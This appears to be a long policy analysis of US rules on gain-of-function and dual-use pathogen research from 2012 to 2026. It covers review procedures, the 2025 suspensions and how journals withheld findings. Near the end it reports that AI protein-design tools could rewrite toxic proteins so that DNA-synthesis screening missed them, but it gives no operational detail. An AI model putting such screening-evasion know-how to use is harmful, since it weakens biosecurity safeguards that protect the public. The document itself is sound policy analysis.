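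That July NIH suspended funding for 40 projects. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the selection, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, has no list of pathogens, and its scope depends on how officials read four things.

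The U.S. Government borrowed its broad definition of *agent* from the federal criminal law on biological weapons. It covers any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of one, that can harm a living organism, spoil food or equipment, or damage natural resources. Read literally, this includes bread mould. The 2024 policy defined the term almost identically, but its two categories narrowed the policy's scope.

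The *effects* are the seven listed in the order, slightly broadened. The effect on susceptibility now covers human, animal and plant hosts, although Cobb's summary for biologists gives the order's human-only version. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules.

Whether work is banned or reviewed depends on how likely it is to have one of the effects. The order covered work that seeks or achieves one of them, and the policy adds work with "a substantial risk" of achieving one. Agencies are barred from funding any such work that could also have serious enough consequences, which the policy classes as dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that "could potentially" have one of the effects counts as potential gain-of-function research, and can go ahead if a federal review body confirms that it does not meet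 the definition of the dangerous kind. The drafters explain "has the potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, wording they took from the 2024 policy, but they do not explain "substantial". A researcher therefore has to tell a substantial risk from a non-trivial one before applying for a grant, and failing to identify a dangerous project can lead to a loss of federal funding for up to five years.

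The definition of a risk mitigation plan makes the boundary even harder to find. Researchers with borderline projects must write such a plan, and the drafters specify that it is "not a plan on how to allow for" dangerous or potential gain-of-function research. Yet the scope table permits potential gain-of-function research after review. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the difference between the two categories "ambiguous as written".

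The *consequences* must be "significant" and "negative", which the drafters define as "substantially negative" for public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Their examples include a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, and trade losses tied to a farm commodity. They also say that losses in tourism, hunting and fishing could add up to a significant consequence.

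The negative effects "could include an information hazard". The policy doesn't define the term, which usually means knowledge that could help someone do harm if it spread. The drafters' examples concern outbreaks and economic losses, but under this clause an experiment that is safe in the laboratory could lose its funding because of what readers might learn from the paper. In 2012 officials treated that risk mainly as a question of how to communicate the results, whereas now it can help put the experiment off limits.

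#### Work on computers and work abroad

The policy is much more permissive about computing. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if that research designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. The binding requirements of earlier policies also did not cover computational work, although the 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous agent.

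Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that a federal group will monitor AI and biology instead of restricting them. A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a letter warning that AI could seriously erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons. They wanted mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would catch a dangerous design when someone tries to build it. That is a reasonable place for a control, but the policy seems inconsistent about information hazards. A paper describing a finished experiment may count as a hazard, while the same laboratory can use federal money to design a new agent on a computer.

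The policy restricts research abroad more than the order did. The order ended funding for non-gain-of-function work in countries of concern only if the work could reasonably pose a threat. The policy prohibits all life sciences research in those countries, and defines life sciences as any study or use of living organisms. It keeps the threat test only for other countries with weak oversight. A survey of songbirds in a country of concern would therefore lose federal support because of its location.

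### Two projects under six texts

Two hypothetical projects illustrate the changes. One would study whether highly pathogenic avian influenza, which was on the 2012 list, can adapt to spread between mammals. The other would study how tuberculosis bacteria, which were not on the list, become resistant to a standard medicine, to help doctors choose treatments. The tuberculosis project would produce some resistant bacteria in the process.

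| Text | Avian influenza project | Tuberculosis project |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 policies | Covered, with a plan to reduce the risk, if officials judge the results open to misuse | Outside, because the bacterium is not listed |
| 2017 guidance | Special review if the result is likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Outside, because resistance alone does not make it a pandemic pathogen |
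| 2024 policy (replaced) | Category 2 if the result could cause a pandemic; otherwise Category 1 if open to misuse | Outside, because a footnote excludes tuberculosis from Category 1 and the work does not fit Category 2 |
| 2025 order | Funding suspended | Unclear; NIH suspended many tuberculosis projects |
| 2026 policy | Prohibited | Prohibited or outside, depending on how officials judge the consequences |

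The influenza project was always likely to be controlled, but the result changed from a plan to a ban. The tuberculosis project was clearly outside the policy at first, and its status later became uncertain even though the science had not changed.

Because the researchers intend to produce resistance, one of the 2026 policy's seven effects, the project doesn't fit the review category for work that might have such an effect by accident. Its treatment depends on whether it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". An official who pictures a resistant strain escaping and spreading would have to prohibit the work, while one who considers that tuberculosis spreads slowly and usually responds to other drugs could leave it unregulated. A cautious researcher would probably report the project as borderline and let the review body decide. Projects that NIH had already flagged stay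 paused until the agency issues its guidance and the new review process exists. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that officials planned to implement the policy in mid-November.

### Vaccines, surveillance and countermeasures

Each policy also makes some allowance for work that protects people from the same pathogens. These exceptions to the safety exception have gradually changed too.

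The 2012 policy made an allowance for clinical or agricultural justification, but only for one of the seven effects. The 2017 guidance made much broader exceptions. If researchers altered a pathogen during surveillance, or while developing or producing a vaccine, the result did not count as enhanced, and no official had to make a judgment about it.

When the government considered changing this, the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB) asked it to involve scientists in revising the exemptions and to set measurable thresholds for pandemic pathogens. Its 2023 comments also cited the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which had called the existing definitions vague and warned that removing the blanket exemptions could impede vaccine and surveillance research.

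The 2024 policy kept the exemptions for Category 2 and added one for work on antiviral drugs, but it weakened the wording. It described these experiments as "typically" outside its scope and required researchers to watch for unexpected results. It also let a department head suspend oversight of research on a particular agent for 180 days at a time in an emergency.

The 2026 allowances are weaker again. Researchers may still develop "essential medical products" and countermeasures "to protect against bioterrorism and biological weapons". It is unclear whether this covers a vaccine against an ordinary seasonal disease, because the wording about weapons may also limit the medical products. According to a footnote, officials should weigh the benefit of countermeasures against the possible harm, but it does not specify how much benefit is enough to keep a project out of the prohibited category.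 A faster review, with a target of 30 days, has replaced the emergency waiver.

The text no longer mentions surveillance. Most of this work should still fall outside the policy, because collecting and sequencing natural viruses gives them no new properties. Vaccine makers have more reason to worry, because they sometimes modify a virus to make it grow better. The 2017 and 2024 texts specifically mentioned these high-growth strains, but now each one has to be assessed under the general test.

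### Lists against open standards

The best argument against the lists is that they miss the kind of research that prompted the later rules. The journal Science traced the 2024 overhaul partly to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan that manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the one behind COVID-19. The 2012 policy would not have covered those experiments, whatever they did to the viruses, because none of its 15 agents was a coronavirus. A list can't include a pathogen that nobody has discovered or built yet, and no existing list would cover mirror organisms. A researcher who wants to avoid review can also see from the list which agents to avoid and use, for example, an unlisted relative of a listed virus.

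Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH and a supporter of the 2026 policy, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue" and that the whole biomedical enterprise must assess its risks, according to Nextgov. If he is right, asking every laboratory to consider the consequences of its work makes more sense than exempting those that work with unlisted organisms.

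Scientists favor lists mainly because they are predictable. A laboratory can check a list in a minute, and two universities will get the same answer. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes the immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who believes the policy is meant "to put a chill on" research connected with infectious disease. The policy's text doesn't settle whether that was the intent. Whatever the motive, when the definition is broad and the penalty is a five-year loss of funding, a sensible university will tell its researchers to avoid work that comes close to meeting the definition.

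Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss. He told Reardon that the ways officials could apply the policy range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Under the same open-ended text, a funding agency that favors virology can decide that very little research poses a substantial risk, and its successor can decide the opposite.

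The change from a list to an open-ended test matters more for drift than the number of pathogens covered. Officials have to amend a list to widen it, and people can see the amendment and object, as commenters did before the 2014 policy. Under an open standard, the policy's scope can change through hundreds of separate judgements about what is "substantial" or "significant", most of which leave no public record.

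Officials could have combined a list with a risk test. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009 lists pathogens but also covers unlisted ones in Risk Groups 2 to 4, which classify microbes by the danger they pose to individuals and the public. The Act mainly governs who may handle pathogens, not which experiments to fund, but its structure would also work for funding decisions. The 2024 policy was a similar hybrid. NIH still uses listed categories elsewhere. Its draft biosafety policy would extend laboratory rules from genetically engineered material to all biohazards, but it specifies the four kinds of material that count (NIH 2026).

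On balance, the move away from a fixed list was justified, and the 2026 policy's weakness is that it pairs an open standard with a ban. A vague boundary does limited damage when crossing it leads to a review, because reviewers can correct a bad classification and weigh the benefits of the work. The 2024 policy allowed funding for even the riskiest projects if officials found that the benefits justified the risks, whereas the 2026 policy bans any project they classify as dangerous. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research.

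Agencies could restore much of the lost predictability without a new list by publishing worked examples of projects that are prohibited, subject to review, or exempt. The guidance for the 2024 policy included examples for both of the policy's categories. The 2026 policy requires funding agencies to issue guidance on "roles, responsibilities, and review standards", but it does not require examples, and the Executive Office of the President must approve every agency's plan.

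## Who decides that a research project is covered

For research that might create a pandemic pathogen, an employee of the funding agency used to decide whether a project met the definition. In 2025 the Trump administration told funding agencies to review their grants and suspend anything dangerous, and in 2026 it designed a procedure that adds outside reviewers.

### From the laboratory to the panel

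In 2018, a virologist who wanted an NIH grant to alter an influenza virus needed her university's own committee to approve the work before NIH would fund it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *High Risk Research* (2026). Such committees don't always prevail over researchers. Gillum and colleagues cite research showing that scientists with high status in their institutions often resist safety requirements.

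Outside scientists then judged the proposal's merit and flagged any biohazards. If NIH was considering funding it, a programme officer checked whether it might fall under the framework that HHS, NIH's parent department, had adopted in 2017. The framework covered work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in this research, a committee decided whether the work was covered. If it was, the virologist could accept a further review, remove the experiments in question or submit a new proposal.

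An HHS panel carried out the further review using eight criteria, including whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could cope with an accident. The panel then sent NIH a recommendation, which NIH could reject. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that, according to HHS officials, the National Security Council had left decisions about funding and its conditions to the funder alone.

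The panel could review only proposals that a funder referred to it. If NIAID's committee decided that a proposal fell outside the framework, the panel could not demand to review it.

### Four referrals

The panel reviewed four projects while the framework was active, all referred by NIH, according to *Research Reviews*, a page run by ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated the panel. Two were avian influenza projects that NIH had approved in 2013 and that later fell under the 2014 funding pause. The panel cleared them in 2018, and NIH added reporting requirements. The panel found a third project, also on influenza, acceptable with more safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. The fourth project received no funding.

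Critics thought the panel was too lenient. Britschgi (2025) wrote in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel let almost all of the few projects it reviewed proceed without modification. That is hard to reconcile with ASPR's account that researchers modified three of the four projects, or removed parts of them, to make them acceptable.

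The stronger complaint is that the panel saw so few projects. NIH had identified 21 projects covered by the 2014 pause, and it told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the DURC list. Neither figure is a fair estimate of how many the panel should have seen, because the pause and the DURC policies used different tests. The framework was also meant to cover only a small subset of gain-of-function research, and some researchers may have dropped risky experiments to avoid the review. Outsiders can't tell how much of the shortfall came from funders reading the framework narrowly, because HHS agencies don't publish how many proposals they considered but did not refer to the panel.

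GAO's 2023 audit focused on the referral test. HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", and one expert told GAO that some readers could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". HHS officials agreed that more clarity would help, while NIH officials thought the criteria were already clear. NIAID had nevertheless written its own guidance, in which it instructed staff to include projects when in doubt. Either very few borderline cases came up or the instruction had little effect.

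GAO also couldn't judge whether the panel had the right expertise, because HHS kept its membership confidential. Officials said staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. The auditors accepted the need for care, but thought HHS could publish the members' qualifications and explain how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not acted on either the standard or the disclosure. *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023) reports that the HHS inspector general also concluded that NIH, the funder, needed to improve its oversight of research with potential pandemic pathogens.

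Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that US rules were imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world, and that other governments drew on them. She was defending all the overlapping policies, including the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold listed pathogens. That programme also depended partly on people volunteering information. In April 2021 an official at one institution told it about planned research that could enhance the virus behind COVID-19. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) responded by adding hybrids of that virus with the original SARS virus to its list. In October 2022 Boston University researchers posted work on a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains, which the new listing did not cover.

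### The EcoHealth grant

The most disputed decision about coverage concerned EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit with an NIH grant to study the risk of SARS-like bat coronaviruses emerging in people. The work included experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the researchers built chimeras, viruses that combine genetic material from different viruses.

NIH never referred the grant to the HHS panel. Its officials told GAO that nobody had shown the bat viruses could infect humans, so the viruses did not count as potential pandemic pathogens. The officials also said that NIH did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in people.

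NIH's first reason was about the viruses the researchers started with, but the framework defined an enhanced pathogen by what an experiment produces. Starting with a virus that doesn't infect people makes a dangerous product less likely but doesn't rule it out, so most of NIH's case rests on its second reason, which was a forecast.

Critics could challenge the forecast by citing GAO's 2026 report. It describes studies from 2013 and 2015 showing that certain horseshoe-bat coronaviruses can infect human cells, and it classifies the 2015 study as gain-of-function research of concern under GAO's own, broader definition. But infecting cells in a dish is much weaker evidence than infecting people, and the 2017 definition required a pathogen likely to spread widely and uncontrollably. Someone who applied that definition strictly could accept both studies' findings and still agree with NIH.

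NIH had seen some risk. After EcoHealth reported that it had built SARS-like chimeras, NIH added a condition to the next year's award that required the researchers to stop work on them if the viruses' growth increased by a set amount. The condition could be read as an admission that enhancement was foreseeable, or equally as a sensible precaution against a result that NIH thought unlikely.

In *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know sides with the critics. It obtained emails from mid-2016, during the funding pause, and argues that an NIH committee discussed whether the proposal needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions instead of checking further. GAO, by contrast, accepted that the grant fell outside the 2017 framework and used it as an example of how NIH oversees such research. The scientific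 sources GAO reviewed did not settle the separate question of whether a laboratory accident caused COVID-19.

NIH's reading was defensible, but the procedure was flawed. HHS had created the panel to give a second opinion on forecasts like this, yet the agency that made the forecast decided whether to ask for one. A funder also has a motive to read the definition narrowly, because a referral delays research it wants to support.

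### The forty suspensions of 2025

The executive order of May 2025 pushed the agencies the other way. Two days later, NIH said it would not consider new awards for dangerous gain-of-function research. In a June notice, which the University of Maine passed on to its staff, NIH said it would suspend existing awards for such research and required grant holders to review their ongoing work.

The result was the July list of 40 suspended projects. Britschgi reported that the list included almost no virology, although concern about viruses had prompted the order. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and avian influenza viruses met the new definition and should have been stopped. He accused NIH's virology programme officers of having "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting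 them.

The list fits Ebright's explanation but doesn't prove it. Staff who read the order literally would have flagged research on drug resistance, which may be why tuberculosis projects made up about half the list. That doesn't explain why so few virus projects appeared. NIH said it strongly supported the order and denied a press report that it planned to keep funding the creation of new pandemic viruses.

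If Ebright is right, the suspensions stopped low-risk research and missed some of the riskiest. The administration had changed the instructions but left much of the sorting of projects to the staff who already managed the grants.

NIH also lost two of its advisers on the new rules that August. One of them, Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist, told Britschgi that officials had argued mainly about how much the public would see and whether parts of the government could bypass the process on national security grounds.

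虎嗅网 reported in September 2026 that all 40 projects were still suspended, more than a year after NIH stopped them. Some of the projects concerned antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

### The 2026 procedure, step by step

The July 2026 policy gives researchers the first decision and adds several checks on it. The U.S. Government set out the procedure as follows:

1. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher decides whether the project is dangerous or potential gain-of-function research and signs an attestation. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
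2. If the project may qualify, the researcher and an institutional review entity write an initial risk-benefit analysis. The entity needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they add a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
3. The agency checks the attestations for proposals it may fund and looks for covered projects that the researcher and institution missed.
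4. A single independent review body for the whole government examines potential gain-of-function projects and sends the agency a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
5. An agency head can request a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days, after consulting the White House science director and the national security adviser. The expected benefits must exceed the risks, and the project must either respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency or be critical to national security.
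6. Once the money is awarded, the institutional entity checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.
7. The independent body may audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their work is not covered.
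8. Breaking the rules can cost a researcher or institution its current federal funding and up to five years' eligibility for more. Agencies must also make compliance a condition that matters to payment under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government.

The fast track partly answers the question Nickels raised, because an agency can cite national security to speed up the review but not to skip it.

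The audit is the main improvement on the 2017 framework, because it allows reviewers to look at projects that nobody referred. It might still miss a lot, because "up to 25%" allows the body to audit nothing, and random selection is a poor way to find rare errors. If the body checked 300 negative attestations at random and found no mistakes, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred were wrong. But most life-science proposals have nothing to do with dangerous pathogens, so even if well below 1% of attestations were wrong, those could include every project that matters. The body would probably find more errors by concentrating on work with viruses and other agents that spread easily.

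The penalties also give researchers a reason to report harmless projects, since reporting takes only time, so many low-risk projects may end up in the 90-day queue. The funder still has its old reasons to read the definition narrowly, so researchers may treat more projects as covered than funders do.

The policy also has no rule for who has the last word if the agency disagrees with the independent body's "final recommendation", which is meant to inform the agency's decision. The funding agencies must also set up the body themselves. To protect its independence, ASPR plans to run it through a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that works for the government under a long-term arrangement but outside the ordinary departments. This would put more distance between reviewers and funders than the HHS panel had.

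### Two missed dates

The policy, dated 20 July 2026, gave the agencies 90 days (until 18 October) to establish the review body and 120 days (until 17 November) to issue guidance to institutions.

Neither the body nor the guidance appears to exist as of early December. On its page, ASPR promises more details about the body "at a later date". NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still lists flagged research as paused until the agency establishes its requirements. The agencies may argue that they have until 16 January 2027, because another passage of the policy allows 180 days for implementation guidance. Institutions have until the same day to set up their review entities, but it isn't certain which ones must. One passage requires an entity only where research could be dangerous, and another requires one wherever there is any federal life-science funding.

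Under the 2017 framework, a proposal could go ahead if nobody referred it for review. Now the lack of a reviewer keeps projects suspended, because the suspensions continue until the guidance and the review body are in place. Each month of delay therefore keeps the safety exception at its widest, though nobody has judged the individual projects.

### What outsiders can see

The 2026 policy is more open about federally funded work than the 2017 framework. The independent body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It can omit anything that might compromise security or reveal confidential business information.

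Local decisions may be harder to follow. Since June 2025 NIH has expected the institutions it funds for genetic engineering work to publish their biosafety committees' minutes. The committees that review dual-use and gain-of-function research can be separate and more closed. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), for instance, creates one from members of the Texas university's biosafety committee but excludes that committee's community representatives. The charter predates the new policy, which encourages institutions to include local people but doesn't require it.

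Outsiders see least of the research that is privately funded. The federal ban doesn't apply to it, and the drafters acknowledge that stopping it would require legislation. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must report any privately funded dangerous or potential gain-of-function research to their main federal funder once a year. Agencies then treat the reports as proprietary business information, "as appropriate", and pass the information to the White House. The public report covers only the independent body's recommendations, so readers can't learn from it how many private projects a university reported. A company that receives no federal money doesn't have to report, although the policy warns that ignoring it could affect later funding.

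Some of this secrecy is justified, because a company developing a vaccine could lose valuable information to a competitor, and a detailed list of dangerous experiments might help someone copy them. But neither reason justifies hiding the totals. White House officials could not tell GAO in 2022 how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded, and the new reports may give them their first estimate. Officials at ASPR and CDC have told GAO they would support publishing aggregate figures on their own agencies' reviews. A yearly count of private projects would probably not reveal any company's secrets, and it would help Congress tell whether the ban had stopped risky research or only changed who paid for it.

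## Journals and the withholding of findings

Journal editors receive research regardless of who funded it, so their safety exception can apply to private and foreign work that US funding rules do not cover. They adopted the exception in February 2003 under pressure from two directions.

In *Preserving Scientific Integrity and Safeguarding Our Citizens*, Atlas (2003), then president of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), told a workshop that January that authors had asked to leave critical information out of their articles in case somebody misused it. ASM, which published 11 journals, feared that agreeing would undermine peer review and make results impossible to reproduce. Journals also faced pressure from the federal government. Gottron and Shea (2012), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress, note that the government was considering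 its own rules while the editors developed their policy.

Atlas proposed that the government rely on classification, as NSDD-189 required, and that scientists and publishers refuse to publish whatever they considered unethical. He conceded that recognising dangerous information was "the real problem", because nobody had clearly defined it.

The Journal Editors and Authors Group wrote that some information was too risky to publish but that the group could not yet capture it "with lists or definitions". The group also promised to print papers in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. That promise is hard to reconcile with the option of modifying a paper, because the details most useful to a terrorist are often the ones another laboratory needs. The exception was very loosely defined, and hundreds of people decided separately when it applied, so in principle it could have become extremely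 broad.

### Three papers in 16,000

Journal editors have hardly ever used the safety exception to withhold findings. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects the available counts. After ASM's journals adopted the 2003 guidance, three manuscripts in a sample of 16,000 submissions received an additional biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 papers with dual-use potential among 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason.

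The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) is the most informative case because it screens manuscripts closely. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes the process at its 16 journals. Software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and the names of agents on the government's register of dangerous pathogens, and reviewers answer questions about possible misuse. A flagged paper goes to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former members of the federal biosecurity advisory board. By February 2023, ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with an explanatory editorial.

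Most journals had no such system. *One Study, Two Paths* reports a survey of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals by a team at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. Large publishers have since written policies, but these can rely on decisions made by others. Under Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, researchers must report which authority approved any regulated work.

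Journals have refused a few papers. In his 2015 letter *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, Nightingale cited a study of 127 editors-in-chief, none of whom had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone, but he also recalled an editor at a 2008 meeting who had rejected two. One modelled anthrax attacks. The other dealt with ways to confuse tests for smallpox virus, and its author would not change it to the editor's satisfaction and published it elsewhere.

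Government officials had no more success when they pressed editors directly. In 2005 the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences delayed an accepted paper that modelled a terrorist attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin, after a senior HHS official wrote to object. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, the journal's representatives met officials to discuss their concerns, and the journal then published the article as accepted, with a commentary by the Academy's president.

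The same year, Science published a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises HHS, had approved publication but wanted the authors to add language on the public health benefits. Science left the text unchanged and ran an editorial alongside it. Its editor, Donald Kennedy, who had signed the 2003 statement, wrote that officials could advise but "can't order the nonpublication of a paper" without classifying it.

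### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 the board for the first time advised journals to withhold findings. The papers concerned H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes between people but had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections by May 2012. Two NIH-funded groups, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Kawaoka sent his paper to Nature, and Fouchier sent his to Science. The Dutch government also required an export licence for Fouchier's paper.

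Applying the test the editors had set themselves in 2003, the board found that the harm of publishing the results in full would exceed the benefits. It recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but redact the methods and data that would let someone repeat the experiments. HHS adopted the advice in December and sent it to the authors and editors. It could only ask the journals to comply, because funding the research gave it no authority over them. Both journals voluntarily held the papers back.

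Health officials watching for dangerous strains and scientists working on vaccines had good reasons to see the details, so the board urged the government to build a secure way to share them quickly. HHS promised to work on one, but none existed when the board met again in the spring, and the members repeated the request.

In January 2012 leading influenza researchers, including both authors, paused this kind of work to allow time for debate. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a small group of public health and influenza experts in Geneva, who concluded that the benefits of full publication outweighed the risks. They recommended a plan for explaining the research to the public before publication.

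The WHO group had also considered redaction with restricted access and found legal obstacles. Under an international agreement on pandemic influenza, countries share virus samples and receive some of the benefits of research on them. Gottron and Shea explain that a country that had donated samples might see secret results as a breach of that agreement and share fewer viruses in future. Restricting the results to improve security could therefore have weakened early warning of a pandemic.

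HHS stood by the December advice at first, but NIH asked both research teams for revised manuscripts that reflected the debate. The board reviewed them at the end of March. It voted 18 to 0 to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support a revised version of Fouchier's. The board attributed its change of position to clearer manuscripts, unpublished epidemiological data and a classified security briefing.

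The published findings were less alarming than the first reports. Kawaoka's hybrid virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's strain was less transmissible and caused milder disease than ordinary seasonal influenza. Each genetic change he reported had already appeared in natural viruses, so some experts thought that publishing the changes could help scientists spot a dangerous strain early. Others doubted that surveillance was good enough. These findings did not prove how either virus would behave in people.

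Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing the Fouchier paper, complained in a letter to NIH, quoted by Rappert, that the board had been less interested in weighing risks than in "how to get us out of this difficult situation". The board had also considered international relations and pandemic preparedness but never said how much weight it gave each factor, so outsiders cannot rule out his explanation. According to an analysis published by PRI (2016), key intelligence units saw neither the manuscripts nor the board's deliberations. The classified briefing may have been sound, but some of the people best placed to judge who might misuse the work had not read the manuscripts.

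The decision to publish also depended on the editors' own judgement. Nature commissioned an independent assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. It published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

Nature's editors then announced that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting them to selected readers (though in 2024 the journal published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the program's code). The announcement narrowed Nature's exception without changing the 2003 text, because it ruled out the most obvious way of modifying a risky paper.

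There was no channel for sharing the redacted details with public health laboratories, so redaction would have kept them from almost everybody, not only the general public. That was much harder to defend, and it did a lot to decide the outcome. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that classification was not an alternative, because the researchers had already done the experiments in unclassified laboratories.

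### Botulinum "type H"

In the next well-known case, the researchers themselves initiated the withholding. In 2013 researchers at California's public health department announced a new type of botulinum toxin, which they labelled type H. Botulinum toxins are among the most dangerous to humans, and the researchers knew of no effective treatment for this one. After consulting several federal agencies, they agreed with the journal to publish their paper without the toxin's gene sequence. They also kept the sequence out of the international databases where biologists normally deposit such data, and intended to withhold it until someone had developed an antitoxin.

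This exception was better designed than the H5N1 redaction in one respect, because it had an end condition that outsiders could understand. The condition also matched the danger, since the sequence would be much less useful to an attacker once doctors could treat the poisoning.

To test the premise that no antitoxin worked, other laboratories needed the toxin or a way of making it, and the discoverers controlled both the strain and the sequence. Rival laboratories can fairly complain about any arrangement like this, because the discoverers get credit for a finding that competitors can't examine, and they also decide whether to share evidence that might overturn their own claim. Asking federal agencies for advice made the decision more responsible but didn't make the claim easier to test.

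By mid-2015, tests had shown that the claim was wrong on its most important point, because existing antitoxins could block the toxin. The treatment the researchers were waiting for was therefore already available when they withheld the gene sequence. They had acted reasonably on what they knew, and withholding the sequence unnecessarily probably did much less harm than a mistaken release would have. But the episode is a good argument for giving independent laboratories early access to the material, since their tests could show whether the secrecy was necessary.

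### AI-designed proteins and a neutral keeper

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues set up the kind of channel that was missing in 2012 for their paper *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for sequences that encode dangerous proteins. In 2023 Microsoft researchers noticed that freely available AI design tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that screening software might not recognise it. The paper's team tested this with four developers of such software.

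*AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that screening software missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the developers patched their programs, each missed only a few percent. The researchers waited until the programs were patched to publish the weakness. They still had to decide how to handle the sequences, which readers need to check the result but which could also help someone evade the screens.

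The team sorted its data and methods into tiers by sensitivity. Anyone who wants the more sensitive material, such as AI-generated sequences for potential toxins, must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from science. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* presents the arrangement as a new model of scientific communication that balances openness and security.

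The authors designed the tiers that determine what is restricted, and IBBIS handles the requests and decides who gets access. This division is an improvement on the botulinum case, because a competitor of Microsoft does not have to ask Microsoft for the data. It also spares the editors of Science from vetting applicants, which a journal lacks the staff and expertise to do.

AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, but it is not entirely neutral. Microsoft lists among the paper's authors Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, and James Diggans, a vice president at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience who also chairs the industry's screening consortium. Their expertise was useful, but a scientist who suspects that the patches work less well than the paper claims must request the evidence from an organisation whose employee helped write the paper. IBBIS could easily address this by keeping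 the paper's authors out of decisions on requests and saying that it does so.

Public records would be the other safeguard. To judge whether restricted access is working, outsiders need to know how many people applied, how many IBBIS turned down and why, and how long applicants waited. Publishing these figures as yearly totals would reveal nothing about the proteins. Outsiders also need to know when someone last reviewed the tiers, because a sequence that evaded screening in 2023 may become harmless to release once every company has updated its software.

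### Graded access to biological data and tools

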